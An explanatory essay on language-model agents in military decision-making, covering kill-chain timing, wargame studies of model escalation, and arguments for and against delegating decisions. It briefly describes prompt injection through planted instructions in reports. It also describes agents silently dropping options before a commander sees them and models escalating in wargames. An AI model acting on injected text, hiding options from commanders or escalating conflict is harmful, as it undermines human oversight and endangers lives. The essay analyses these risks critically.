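# Faster military decisions with language-model agents: what wargames show and what delegation risks

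## Military decision cycles and where language-model agents fit in them

A military decision cycle is the repeated sequence in which a force gathers information, makes sense of it, plans, decides and acts. Much of this work falls to staff officers, who collect information and draft and check plans for a commander. Armed forces are now testing whether large language models can do part of it. These models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write text in answer to requests. As an early example, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites a July 2023 Bloomberg report that the US Department of Defense was trying out five such models on military planning.

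The appeal of language-model agents is speed, and the dispute is over how much of the decision cycle to delegate to them to get it. Speed can mean four things: how fast a staff produces options, how fast a commander chooses between them, how short a deadline a wargame's designer sets in the rules, and how long a machine takes to answer a request or react to an event (its latency). A gain in one does not necessarily bring a gain in another.

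### One cycle, from detection to strike

Suppose a drone films a lorry that may be carrying a missile launcher. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraqi crews fired their Scud missiles and drove off before US aircraft could locate them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Compressing the Kill Chain* (2003). *Joint Targeting* (2018), a US doctrine manual from the Joint Chiefs of Staff, lists six steps for dealing with such targets: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

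The cycle starts with detection, when an intelligence analyst or the drone's operators notice the lorry. At this point it is only an "emerging target", something that deserves a second look. During interpretation, analysts turn other sensors on the lorry to confirm what it is and exactly where it is, and they estimate how long it will stay exposed. If the sensors lose it under a bridge, the analysts will probably have to locate it again.

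Planners then work out courses of action, which are complete options for the mission that set out which forces do what, when and where. Here one option might send a jet that is already airborne, another might use rocket artillery, and another might leave the lorry alone and follow it to its depot. Someone has to check whether the force has the aircraft, fuel, sensors and time to carry out each option. Operations staff also check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (orders on when troops may use force) and the list of protected sites, and estimate the likely harm to civilians. The Joint Chiefs of Staff concede that this work can take a long time, and allow staffs to do it in parallel with the earlier steps.

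A commander with the authority to order the strike makes the decision. If the expected civilian harm exceeds a threshold set for the theatre, the case goes up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. When civilians may die, the manual forbids deciding "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". Headquarters then sends the order, and the crew has to receive and understand it, confirm the identification again, and attack. Assessing the damage starts the next cycle.

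The manual gives no times for these steps, and the times vary greatly with the level of command. At the tactical level, where units fight single engagements, aircraft can hit a fleeting target within minutes of the information becoming available, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Contingency and Crisis Execution* (2016). Some of that time is spent on communication. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes two training flights from around 2000. British pilots following spoken directions needed about ten minutes to find their target, while F-16 pilots with a simple data link found and attacked theirs in under one. The American general who flew in both added that a data link cannot get an aircraft that is twenty minutes away to its target in nine.

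Decisions take longer at the operational level, where a headquarters plans a campaign day by day. The U.S. Air Force organises its missions through an air tasking order that normally covers 24 hours and takes 44 to 96 hours to build, so about five orders are in progress at once. Some of that time is needed for ground crews to prepare aircraft and for pilots to fly them in from distant bases.

Political approval can take even longer. In the 1999 Kosovo campaign, more than a dozen allied governments voted on possible targets, and approval took an average of 14 days per target. A single government could presumably move faster. Large war plans take longer still. According to Scale AI's *The Agentic Revolution in War* (2026), a plan for a whole theatre can take up to two years, though Scale AI sells planning software to the Pentagon and has an interest in making the old process look slow.

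A tool that drafts options faster shortens one part of the cycle but does not shorten flight times or allied votes. Armed forces also save time in an older way, by making decisions in advance. For urgent targets, the Joint Chiefs of Staff advise commanders to decide as much as possible beforehand, including who may attack what, and to give authority to whichever command post has the best information about the situation.

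### Boyd's loop

The usual argument for speed goes back to John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot and strategist. He described every contest as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting, now known as the OODA loop. In the lorry example, detection is observing and interpretation is orienting. Deciding covers planning, checking and the commander's choice, and acting covers the order and the strike.

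Much of the later debate rests on a slide by Boyd, which Richards (2017) reproduces in *The Essence of Strategy*. Boyd wrote that to win, a side should operate at a faster tempo than its adversary "or, better yet, get inside" the adversary's cycle. Tempo is the number of decision cycles a force completes in a given time. Getting inside the opponent's cycle means changing the situation before the opponent has understood it, and then changing it again. Suppose the force destroys the launcher, jams the radios of the headquarters that sent it, and moves troops up a road that the staff there thought was quiet, all before they have understood the first report. They will then issue orders for a situation that no longer exists.

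Speed is only part of Boyd's idea. He developed it while studying why the YF-16 fighter prototype had outflown its rival by far more than performance charts predicted, and concluded that the YF-16 could switch between manoeuvres more quickly. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) uses his briefings to show that when he extended the idea to armies, the aim became to reduce the enemy's capacity to adapt while improving one's own. The forces he admired were quicker, more irregular and harder to read than their opponents. An article published by the operations-research society INFORMS (2010) criticises people for often reducing the idea to "the shorter OODA loop always wins". By Boyd's account, a staff gains rather little from producing many predictable plans quickly, or from planning quickly with a wrong picture of the situation.

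### What a language-model agent does in the cycle

A language-model agent is a large language model with a goal, a memory and tools, so it can carry out several steps by itself. Scale AI describes a continuous loop in which the agent interprets the task, takes an action, observes the result and updates its approach. If an officer asked for three ways to stop the launcher within fifteen minutes, the agent could query a database for aircraft in range and their fuel, simulate each attack, compare the impact points with the list of protected sites, drop any option that fails and write up the rest.

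Scale AI is building agents for two parts of Boyd's loop. Some sift sensor reports and redirect sensors, to help with observing and orienting. Others draft and test courses of action, to help with deciding. The planning work is part of Thunderforge, a project that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced in March 2025. By January 2026, testing was under way at the US commands for the Indo-Pacific and Europe. Scale AI concedes that standard measures of AI reliability are still immature. In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) report that language models in experiments at the US Army War College lacked dependable calculation, real geographical reasoning and reliable long-term memory. They acknowledge that the technology has since advanced. An agent can pass its arithmetic to other software, but it still has to pick the right tool and give it the right numbers.

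Older military automation is much narrower than a language-model agent. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that ships carry as a last defence against missiles, can select and engage targets under defined conditions without a person firing each shot. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that the Navy's Aegis system and the Army's Patriot batteries can do the same. None of these systems can weigh whether to follow a lorry instead of destroying it. Image recognition, which the Pentagon introduced on a large scale through Project Maven, takes in a picture and returns a label and a position. A language model accepts almost any request and returns open-ended text, which makes it useful to a military staff but also makes its failures hard to list in advance.

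The two families also work on different time scales, a difference that discussions of "machine speed" tend to overlook. Kunstmann (2025) writes in *Close-in Weapons Systems* that close-in guns exist for "automated responses that exceed human reaction times". ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* gives a time scale of milliseconds for the systems that protect vehicles against rockets, and seconds for Aegis and Patriot.

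A language model takes seconds to minutes to write a plan because it produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token requires a new round of computation. At an illustrative 50 tokens a second, a plan of 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words, takes 40 seconds. An agent that drafts a plan, waits for a simulation and revises several times will need minutes. This is faster than a human staff but far too slow for stopping an incoming missile. The need for automatic missile defence is therefore a poor argument for automatic planning, because a commander who has time to wait two minutes for a plan may well have time to read it.

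### From advice to full delegation

How much a person still decides depends on what the agent's output is allowed to trigger. With advice, the agent informs, ranks or drafts, and the commander is free to choose any option, including one the agent never proposed. With approval, the agent proposes a specific action, such as the jet strike on the lorry, and nothing happens until a person consents. Under supervision with a veto, the strike goes ahead unless someone stops it. Under full delegation, the agent acts within limits that people set earlier, and nobody is in a position to intervene in time.

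Advice and approval count as decision support, in which software informs or recommends and a person formally decides. Under delegation, the machine's output takes effect without a person making the choice. The same weapon can operate in more than one mode. Patriot has a semi-automatic mode and an automatic mode in which the machine does much more. A psychologist with long experience of the system, writing for the think tank CNAS (2017), calls the semi-automatic mode "very much an operator-in-the-loop system". Aegis operators can override the system's pairing of weapons with targets, but ARI estimates that they have only a few seconds to do so.

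Military writers usually speak of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". The second phrase has no settled meaning, so readers can't tell from it alone what the human can refuse. Cowen and Williams (2021), in *Is Human-On-the-Loop the Best Answer for Rapid Relevant Responses?*, use it for a person who controls only the planning of what the automation will do. Scale AI uses it for commanders who no longer approve every action but still choose between larger courses of action. Others use it for a supervisor with a veto.

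Delegation can also happen without a rule that permits it. Rivera and colleagues warn that people who rely on an agent's advice may carry it out with minimal deliberation, so that the agent effectively makes the decision. The tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement is called automation bias. A similar problem arises when agents make decisions within the staff, which Wilcox and Metcalf call "agentic staff processing" and define as letting machines make staff decisions autonomously in pursuit of an objective. If an agent drops the option of following the lorry before the briefing, the commander approves one of two strikes and may never learn that not striking was an option. Meaningful human judgement therefore requires a person with the time, information, skill and authority to reject what the machine proposes.

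### Wargames, and the models inside them

Most of what we know about such agents comes from wargames, simulated conflicts in which the players' choices shape events. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) divides wargames into those that teach and those that answer a question. The second kind, analytic games, includes exploratory games, which probe a new problem and may run only once or twice, and games designed to be repeated many times. An exploratory game can reveal a danger that nobody had thought of, and the players' explanations afterwards are often its most valuable result. To learn how often that danger would occur, researchers need repeated games in which they change one condition at a time.

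A language model can serve as an adviser, a player or an adjudicator in a wargame. An adviser helps human players. In an Army War College game in July 2025, for example, one team could consult Donovan, a Scale AI system running OpenAI's GPT-4o. A player makes the moves itself. Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of a model each govern an invented country for 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions that ranged from trade talks to a nuclear attack. An adjudicator decides what follows from the players' moves. In the same experiment, a separate model described the consequences at the end of each day, but fixed rules determined the changes in each country's armed forces and economy, so that model had little influence over the course of the game.

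A model's role in a wargame limits what the results can show. A game with a model as adviser tests people and the model together. Panda and Reddie insist that a game between models yields data on models and no direct evidence of how human leaders behave. A model that adjudicates can bias the results of either kind of game, for instance by describing a world in which threats always work.

Many of these games measure escalation, an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict. Rivera and colleagues quote the political scientist Michael Brecher, whose definition covers the growth of a crisis, a shift from non-violence to violence, and a shift from little or no violence to severe violence. They also draw on the nuclear strategist Herman Kahn, who arranged increasingly dangerous actions on an escalation ladder. In wargame research, such a ladder is a ranked list that runs from concession to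 all-out nuclear war. Researchers can place each move on the ladder, give more serious moves more weight and add up a score, which is roughly how Rivera and colleagues compared their models. The ranking and weights are still the researchers' judgement, and how escalatory a move is depends heavily on context. A strike on the lorry that would be routine in the third week of a war could start one if it came during a crisis in which nobody had yet fired.

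## The case for delegating more in order to decide faster

Boyd's theory gives commanders a reason to want a higher tempo. Some defence technologists and Pentagon officials go further, arguing that agents should take over most staff planning and, when time is short, some decisions. In *Agentic Warfare Is Here. Will America Be the First Mover?*, Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer (2025) make the boldest case, arguing that the first side to adopt agents will gain an advantage that is "overwhelmingly decisive at every level of warfare" and that the West may never catch up if it adopts them second.

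Tadross and Strohmeyer are executives at Scale AI and declare a commercial interest. Benjamin Jensen directs the Futures Lab at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Jensen and Strohmeyer also wrote the CSIS report on military staffs, and Tadross co-signed the foreword to Scale AI's paper on agentic warfare. The three texts agree closely, but they are not independent assessments.

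Flournoy (2023), a former head of policy at the Pentagon, warned that the United States could lose its military superiority unless it adopted "responsible AI" faster.

### From tempo to delegation

The argument begins with Boyd's idea of deciding and acting faster than an opponent can respond. Scale AI compares this to playing chess with three moves for each of the opponent's. The company also expects speed to deter war, because a government has less reason to attack if it thinks its plans will be overtaken within hours.

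Advocates of delegation also argue that human staffs are the slowest part of the decision cycle. Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer put the traditional Western cycle at 24 to 72 hours, and expect agents to offer crisis options within seconds. Adding officers does not solve the problem because, as Jensen writes in Defense One's *AI is about to reshape command structures* (2025), headquarters have grown to handle air, space and information warfare, and each extra person now adds less and makes coordination harder.

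Scale AI gives simulation as an example of the delay. The Pentagon has hundreds of simulation models that could test a course of action before a commander chooses it. Running one takes a specialist and sometimes several days, so staffs in a crisis often drop this step first. With the company's planning system, an officer would ask a question in ordinary language, and agents would run the simulation, read the results, change some assumptions and run it again. Scale AI says this cuts the testing of a plan from weeks or months to hours or days. It concedes that plans that update themselves from live sensor data do not exist yet.

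Advocates also point to China. Scale AI cites Chinese military writing about an AI "command brain" for battle planning and a count of 81 Chinese government projects that used language models in the first half of 2024. They argue that if a rival is going to field such agents anyway, American restraint will only leave American commanders reacting to moves they have not had time to understand.

The argument so far supports faster planning. It becomes a case for delegation if agents need only minutes to find a target and prepare a strike, because waiting for a person's approval may then be the longest delay left. This is why Scale AI wants commanders "on the loop". Jamming strengthens the case, since a drone that has lost its radio link cannot receive approval and can only act on earlier instructions or do nothing.

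Scale AI suggests giving agents more autonomy when an action is urgent, tightly limited or largely reversible. It suggests that a person directly decide on targeting individuals, fighting in cities and taking steps that could escalate a war, even if this takes longer. In the lorry example, an agent might move a second drone to the far side of the bridge without asking anyone, but a person would still decide whether to bomb the lorry in a town.

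### A smaller staff built around agents

In *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025) propose three designs for a headquarters built for this speed. The designs would replace the structure that most modern staffs still keep from Napoleon's time, in which intelligence, operations, logistics and other functions have separate sections.

A Networked Staff keeps these sections but shrinks them and gives each its own agent. The intelligence agent might predict where enemy troops will cross a river and pass the prediction to the artillery agent, which picks areas to shell and checks ammunition stocks. Officers review the agents' output, which catches errors but can slow the flow of information. The design breaks down if the links between agents fail.

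A Relational Staff replaces the staff sections with several clusters of agents that each produce a complete plan within seconds. A commander could ask one cluster to plan a defence of the river and another to plan a strike before the enemy reaches it, then choose between the two plans. This design needs the fewest people but depends heavily on the commander knowing what to ask.

In an Adaptive Staff, a small team of officers works with a planning agent. Other agents keep revising the plan as reports come in on supplies, the condition of units and enemy movements. Officers guide these revisions instead of choosing between finished plans. Jensen and Strohmeyer prefer this design, though they warn that constant revision could delay action or leave units working from different versions of the plan.

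To compare the designs, the researchers loaded more than 200 texts on staff history, US doctrine, Chinese doctrine and sociology into Scale AI's Donovan platform. They then gave ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini the same prompts and had them assess how each staff would cope with three Chinese campaigns: a blockade, a wave of strikes on headquarters and supply hubs, and a landing. Officers discussed the answers in three workshops of about ten people each, but the scores came from the language models.

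| Campaign | Networked | Relational | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blockade | 3.37 | 3.60 | 4.07 |
| Firepower strike | 4.10 | 3.50 | 4.40 |
| Landing | 3.30 | 4.60 | 4.23 |
| Overall average as published | 3.59 | 3.90 | 4.39 |

The Adaptive Staff came first overall but lost the landing scenario to the Relational Staff, although the report's summary says it won every scenario. The three Adaptive scores average 4.23, not the reported 4.39, so there is an error somewhere in the figures. The averages for the other two designs are correct, and the ranking stays the same either way.

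More seriously, the scores come from three language models rating written descriptions of staffs that nobody had built. Each design received 90 ratings, and the differences between designs were statistically significant, but 90 ratings from three models are not 90 independent judgements, and the models could agree and still be wrong about war. The report lists as a key finding that smaller staffs produced more viable options faster than "larger legacy organizations", but its published scores cannot support that claim because the researchers did not score a traditional staff or time anyone.

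Jensen and Strohmeyer call the results "only illustrative" and ask for wargames that pit different staffs against each other. They also acknowledge funding from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which is responsible for spreading AI through the US military. Their report is best read as a set of designs worth testing.

Jensen and Strohmeyer also argue for keeping people in the process early in a blockade, when the rules of engagement are unclear and a local clash could start a war. At that stage, they consider the people who make the choices in a Relational Staff an "irreplaceable safeguard", and they cite the restraint of Soviet submarine commanders during the Cuban Missile Crisis. They still judge the Adaptive Staff the better basis for future operations as a whole.

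### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

Much of this thinking is now US policy. On 9 January, Secretary Pete Hegseth issued a memorandum setting out the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense. He ordered an "AI-first" force and started seven flagship projects, each due to give a first demonstration within six months. One of them, Agent Network, is to develop agents for battle management and decision support, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

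Under the heading "Speed Wins", Hegseth tells the department to treat cycle time and the rate of adoption as "decisive variables". Every flagship project must report monthly on how quickly it puts AI into use and how quickly operations then run. Fast adoption doesn't guarantee fast operations, since a headquarters can install a new model in a week and still take three days to approve a plan. Most of the memorandum's deadlines concern adoption, including a demand that troops receive the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release.

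Hegseth also writes that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, which in AI research usually means how closely a system's behaviour matches what people intend. He also does not estimate either risk, so he sets a priority without showing that it is correct. The public text contains no rule on when a person must approve what an agent does, so Agent Network could produce tools that only advise or tools that act.

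Some advocates of agents disagree with the Pentagon about testing. Hegseth lists testing and certification among the areas where the department must remove "blockers", and creates a monthly board that can waive requirements not set by law. Scale AI calls testing a strategic imperative and says commanders must not hand authority to a system without good reason to trust it. The company sells testing services as well as agents, but its point follows from its own argument, because a commander who does not trust an agent will check all its work and lose much of the time saved.

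### When a person cannot respond in time

The case for delegation is strongest where waiting for a person means not responding at all. Scale AI cites Aegis, Patriot and Phalanx, whose automatic modes navies and armies accepted decades ago because they would otherwise be hit. The company expects the same reasoning to extend to hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and large drone attacks. It quotes Army Secretary Dan Driscoll as saying that a human brain cannot keep up with a thousand approaching drones.

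Language-model agents are too slow for missile defence but better suited to cyber defence. An agent can read system logs, recognise an intrusion and disconnect a computer. An intruder may need minutes or hours to move through a network, which gives the agent time to respond.

The US Army explored delegating more to AI in a wargame at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026. Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes a 2027 scenario in which a crisis in the Pacific has grown into a cyber war, and an adversary uses AI to launch wave after wave of attacks that adapt to the Army's defences. Executives from 14 technology companies proposed responses, and officers and officials questioned them. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, the head of Army Cyber Command, said afterwards that telling people to "patch faster" was unrealistic. He wanted to know where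 AI could act autonomously.

Eubank's staff are now working on a "risk continuum", a scale for how much freedom agents should have in different circumstances. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, suggested that the Army might accept more risk under heavy attack in wartime than in peacetime. This makes sense for actions that are easy to undo, such as disconnecting a laptop, where a mistake might disrupt one person's work for an afternoon. But an agent that wrongly disconnects the server that schedules ammunition deliveries could disrupt supplies just as an enemy attack would.

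The wargame was a half-day seminar and did not simulate the attacks move by move. Its designers assumed that the attacks would come faster than people could handle, so it could not test whether that would happen. Many of the companies present sell cyber defences. The U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026) describes a plan to start pilots of promising tools within 30 to 90 days, which could provide the missing evidence.

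### Tired officers and visible headquarters

Advocates also claim that agents are steadier than people. Scale AI says they reduce the effects of bias and fatigue. The claim about fatigue is plausible, since a staff planning through its third night without sleep will make mistakes from exhaustion that an agent will not. An agent also does not fear for its life, so it cannot panic as a person can. Its choices in a crisis may still be no calmer than a person's, which wargames can test.

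Machines have weaknesses too. Scale AI describes a 2020 Pentagon trial of image-recognition software for spotting intruders on security cameras. In bright daylight or full darkness, the software matched or beat human guards. At dawn and dusk it did so badly that the testers advised having the maximum number of guards on duty and even switching the software off. Agents may also wear out the people who remain. Jensen and Strohmeyer warn that a small staff could receive more options and updates than it can absorb.

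Another argument for delegation is that a headquarters with fewer people is more likely to survive, because it can emit fewer electronic signals, move more often and spread out. An image published by Defense One shows the electronic emissions from a US brigade training in California, with the command posts glowing bright red. An enemy with similar sensors would know where to aim. Jensen and Strohmeyer fear that a concentrated staff might not survive the opening salvo of a war with China.

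A smaller headquarters may be harder to find, but it may also be easier to cripple. If its staff depends on agents, it needs computing power and data links, which an enemy can jam or hack. It also has fewer trained officers, so each loss does more harm. Jensen and Strohmeyer concede that survival depends more on a dispersed and resilient network than on how the staff is organised.

### What has to be true

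Most of the case for delegation rests on claims that evidence could refute, although how much risk a country should accept to avoid losing a war is partly a question of values.

The case for delegating more rests partly on the claim that staff work, rather than flight times or allied votes, is what slows a force down. The US Air Force's DASH experiments, which compared software with human planners, test the time saved more directly than anything in the CSIS report.

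The plans also have to be good. Military Strategy Magazine notes that the case for agentic staffs assumes language models are suitable for planning whole campaigns, including the parts that require judgement. If they are not, a faster force will only make its mistakes sooner. Scale AI warns that an attacker could also cause mistakes by hiding instructions in a report or web page that an agent reads, which might lead the agent to produce a plausible but wrong plan that hurried officers approve.

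The argument that the United States should delegate more to keep up with its rivals holds only if China's agents work. Scale AI admits that many Chinese systems are immature, that China's command culture is brittle and that its forces have not fought a large war since 1979. If Chinese commanders hand decisions to unreliable agents, the United States may gain more by exploiting the resulting errors than by delegating in the same way.

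Finally, the case for delegation depends on human approval taking enough time to matter. Suppose a decision takes 24 hours, of which the commander uses one. If agents cut the other 23 hours to ten minutes, the whole decision takes 70 minutes, about 95 per cent less, and the commander still has the full hour. Removing the commander would save at most one more hour. That hour would be decisive against a missile, but in a campaign planned days ahead, advocates would have to show that saving it wins battles. Otherwise, they have a case for faster staffs but not for delegating the decision.

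## The case against letting speed set what is delegated

Critics of delegation think the time a commander spends on a decision is worth keeping. They accept that agents can draft plans faster, and few of them object to automatic guns that stop incoming missiles. But they think the limit on delegation should depend on how much harm a mistake could do and whether anyone could undo it, not on how little time there is. If a decision could start or widen a war, they want governments to find more time for it.

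Much of this case comes from research on nuclear weapons. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who worked on emerging technology at the Pentagon until 2024, first made the argument in *When Speed Kills* (2019) and restates it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026). He argues that if AI speeds up conventional war, a government may fear losing before it has time to think about its nuclear weapons. It might then adopt launch on warning (firing when sensors report an attack) or pre-delegation (letting officers launch without a further order). Faster agents could therefore make nuclear war more likely even if nobody connects one to a nuclear missile.

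A few writers have extended the argument for speed even to nuclear weapons. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) quotes Lowther and McGiffin, who suggested in 2019 that the United States might need an automated nuclear response based on AI to keep its deterrent credible. Nearly all scholars, including the relative optimists, see substantial risk in removing people from nuclear decisions. They agree much less about conventional war.

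### What thirteen days bought

Time in a crisis lets analysts correct a first report, diplomats work out what the other side is signalling, allies object and leaders change their minds. The Cuban Missile Crisis is the standard example. On 16 October 1962, President Kennedy learned that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba, and that day he and most of his advisers favoured bombing them. By 21 October he had settled on a naval blockade instead.

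In those five days, analysts had found more sites, some for longer-range missiles, so the attack would have to be bigger. The Air Force could not promise to destroy every missile. Some advisers, including the president's brother Robert, had argued that a surprise attack would be wrong and might provoke a Soviet move against Berlin. The following week, Latin American governments backed the blockade, and two letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, showed what he might accept. On 28 October he agreed to withdraw the missiles. Kennedy promised publicly not to invade Cuba and privately to remove American missiles from Turkey.

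An early air strike might have led to an invasion. American troops would then have met about 40,000 Soviet soldiers armed with short-range nuclear weapons that Washington did not know were there.

During the crisis, Kennedy and his advisers also agreed on 23 October that if a Soviet battery shot down an American spy plane, the Air Force would attack the battery. Four days later a battery shot one down and killed the pilot, but Kennedy held back the attack. Soviet officers in Cuba had fired without Moscow's permission, so the attack would have punished Khrushchev for a shootdown he had not ordered. An agent authorized to apply the agreed rule would have had no reason to wait.

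Advocates of faster agents can answer that Kennedy only had time because a spy plane found the missiles before most were ready to fire. Software that found them in September would have given him weeks. Horowitz similarly argues that if software recognises a missile launch sooner, a leader has longer to think and may be less likely to act on a false alarm. Waiting was also risky. Soviet crews used the time to get launchers ready, and on 27 October another American spy plane strayed into Soviet airspace, which could have set off a war by accident.

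One crisis that ended well cannot show that slower crises usually end well. Experiments on time pressure would have to test that. The advocates' answer also does not justify taking the decision away from Kennedy.

### Flash wars

Leaders who want time to decide may still lose it if two fast systems react to each other. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger and Pentagon official now at CNAS, calls the result a "flash war", in which automated systems escalate a conflict faster than people can control it. The term was already in use when Defense One (April 2015) warned that autonomous weapons could set off a feedback loop, and that the danger was especially acute in cyberspace, where a defensive program might trace an attack and hack back.

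A feedback loop can arise even when every system works as designed. Suppose two countries each program a system to answer any attack with one that is 50 per cent stronger, which each regards as firm deterrence. After ten responses, the latest attack is about 58 times as strong as the first. If each response were half as strong as the last attack, the exchange would die out. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) likewise distinguishes loops that amplify behaviour from loops that dampen it, and treats speed as the distinguishing feature of a flash crash. In the example, the attacks grow by the same factor whether the systems respond once a day or once a second, but people have ten days to notice in the first case and ten seconds in the second.

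Scharre's model is the stock-market crash of 6 May 2010. The American regulators of futures (the CFTC) and shares (the SEC) reconstructed it in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Traders were already nervous that day because of bad economic news from Europe, the CFTC commissioner Chilton recalls in *Crash Cart* (2010). At 2:32 p.m. an investment firm began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, which track an index of large American companies and were together worth over $4 billion. The firm's algorithm set the pace of selling by the market's trading volume, regardless of price.

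High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within moments, bought some of these contracts and began passing them to each other. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that in the worst 14 seconds these traders accounted for over 27,000 contracts, about 49 per cent of all trading, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. Trading volume soared although few people wanted to buy, and the selling algorithm responded to the volume by selling faster. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes, according to the regulators' report, excerpted in Mother Jones (2010). Other traders spread the fall to ordinary shares. The episode briefly erased almost $1 trillion in market value, according to *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025).

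An automatic safeguard ended the fall in the E-Mini. In testimony to the US Senate, Duffy (2010) describes a drop of 12.75 points in about half a second, after which the exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause gave traders a chance to place new orders and led to the recovery. Some individual shares kept falling for several minutes.

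Scharre, in an article published by CNAS (2018), points out that regulators have installed circuit breakers to halt trading when prices move too fast, but that battlefields have none. An exchange can stop all its traders at once, and the US government can impose rules on every American exchange, but no authority has that power over both the United States and China. Exchanges can also cancel trades made at absurd prices, but nobody can undo an air strike that has killed people.

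In other ways the risk is lower in war than in the market, because war moves more slowly. Aircraft and troops may take hours to arrive, so a commander can often recall them, and language-model agents are far slower than trading software. A flash war is therefore most plausible in cyberspace or between drones and air defences that already face each other. It could still cause a larger war. If an automated cyberattack reached a network that carried both conventional and nuclear orders, the other side might mistake it for the start of a nuclear first strike.

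Defenders of delegation can answer that armed forces should build their own circuit breakers, as the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes for military decision-support systems. A circuit breaker might require an agent to stop and call an officer after three retaliatory attacks. In the earlier example, this would end the exchange well before the attacks grew 58 times stronger, provided both sides had one. If only one side did, the other could keep attacking during the pause, and a commander under fire would be tempted to switch the circuit breaker off.

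### The race as a game

Scharre thinks competition could push armed forces into delegating more than they want to. Rodriguez, who interviewed him for the podcast of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, quotes the former deputy defense secretary Robert Work, who asked how the United States would respond if its rivals handed decisions to machines that decided faster but badly.

A simple game shows why this could trap both sides. Countries A and B each choose whether people or agents make urgent decisions. Each ranks the four possible results from 1 (worst) to 4 (best). The first number in each cell is A's ranking and the second is B's.

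| | B keeps people deciding | B delegates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps people deciding** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A delegates** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

A does better by delegating whatever B does. It gets 4 rather than 3 if B keeps people deciding, and 2 rather than 1 if B delegates. The same is true for B, so both delegate and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had kept people deciding. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

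The table is right only if delegating gives a country an advantage over a rival that holds back, and holding back is worse than delegating when the rival delegates. Both countries must also be worse off when both delegate than when neither does, for example because their gains in speed cancel out and the risk of accidental war remains.

Advocates of delegation make the first two claims, but neither is settled. If hasty agents waste missiles on decoys, a country's best response to a delegating rival might be to keep its own commanders in charge. If delegation brings no advantage over a restrained rival, but a country that holds back alone still does badly, each side would prefer restraint as long as it trusted the other. It would delegate only out of fear, so reassurance could stop the race. The table also treats delegation as all or nothing, but a country could let agents defend a base against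 drones and still require a person to approve strikes abroad.

Verification changes the game because it lets each country make its restraint depend on the other's. Suppose they play once a year, and the numbers now measure how much each country gains. Both hold back until one catches the other delegating, after which both delegate for good. A country that cheats gets 4 a year until its rival catches it and 2 a year from then on, instead of 3 every year. Let *d* be the value a government puts on a gain next year relative to the same gain this year, and *T* the number of years before its rival catches it. Holding back is at least as good as cheating if *d* to the power *T* is at least one half.

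If inspectors catch cheating within a year, restraint holds as long as each government values next year at least half as much as this one. If they need ten years, that minimum rises to about 93 per cent. Fast detection therefore makes restraint much easier to sustain. But if the first side to adopt agents gains a decisive advantage, as Jensen, Tadross and Strohmeyer claim, a government that cheats might win a war before inspectors catch it, even if they need only a year.

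Detection would be difficult because, as Horowitz notes, outsiders cannot directly observe how autonomous a system is. A drone that waits for permission looks the same as one that does not, and a software update could turn the first into the second. He proposes an agreement modelled on the 1972 US–Soviet deal on incidents at sea, under which countries would share information about autonomous systems in the field. He thinks the original deal reduced the risk of accidental conflict only mildly, and expects a new one to work best in peacetime. Rivals can at least agree on a principle, as Presidents Biden and Xi did in November 2024 when they agreed that people should control nuclear weapons.

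Advocates of delegation conclude that without verification, a country that holds back alone ends up with a payoff of 1. This objection is serious in drone defence, where a few seconds can determine who survives, but much weaker in campaign planning.

### How advice turns into delegation

A government that rejects delegation could still drift into it. Suppose a headquarters lets an agent draft plans, and officers check every line. The plans are good, so after a few months the officers check only the parts that have gone wrong before. The headquarters then moves its spare planners elsewhere, because nobody has needed a rival plan for a long time. Senior commanders get used to quick answers and ask for more of them. An officer who approves four plans in an eight-hour shift can spend two hours on each. With sixty plans, the officer has eight minutes for each and no planners to write an alternative,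 and so still has the authority to reject a plan but can no longer judge when to do so.

James Johnson, who studies AI and nuclear strategy, warned in *Delegating Strategic Decision-Making to Machines* (2020) that decision-support tools would be destabilising if defence planners came to see them as a cure for human error. His reason was that the tools would then replace the critical thinking, empathy and intuition of the people they were meant to support.

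Horowitz describes how this could happen in nuclear early warning. If a country trusted its software completely, it might employ fewer watch officers or none. In 1983, a Soviet warning system indicated an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly reported a malfunction. A future system might have no officer in Petrov's place, or one who believes the screen because of automation bias.

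Finance went through a similar slow change before its 2010 crash. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that the market collapsed in minutes, but the move to automated high-frequency trading had taken years.

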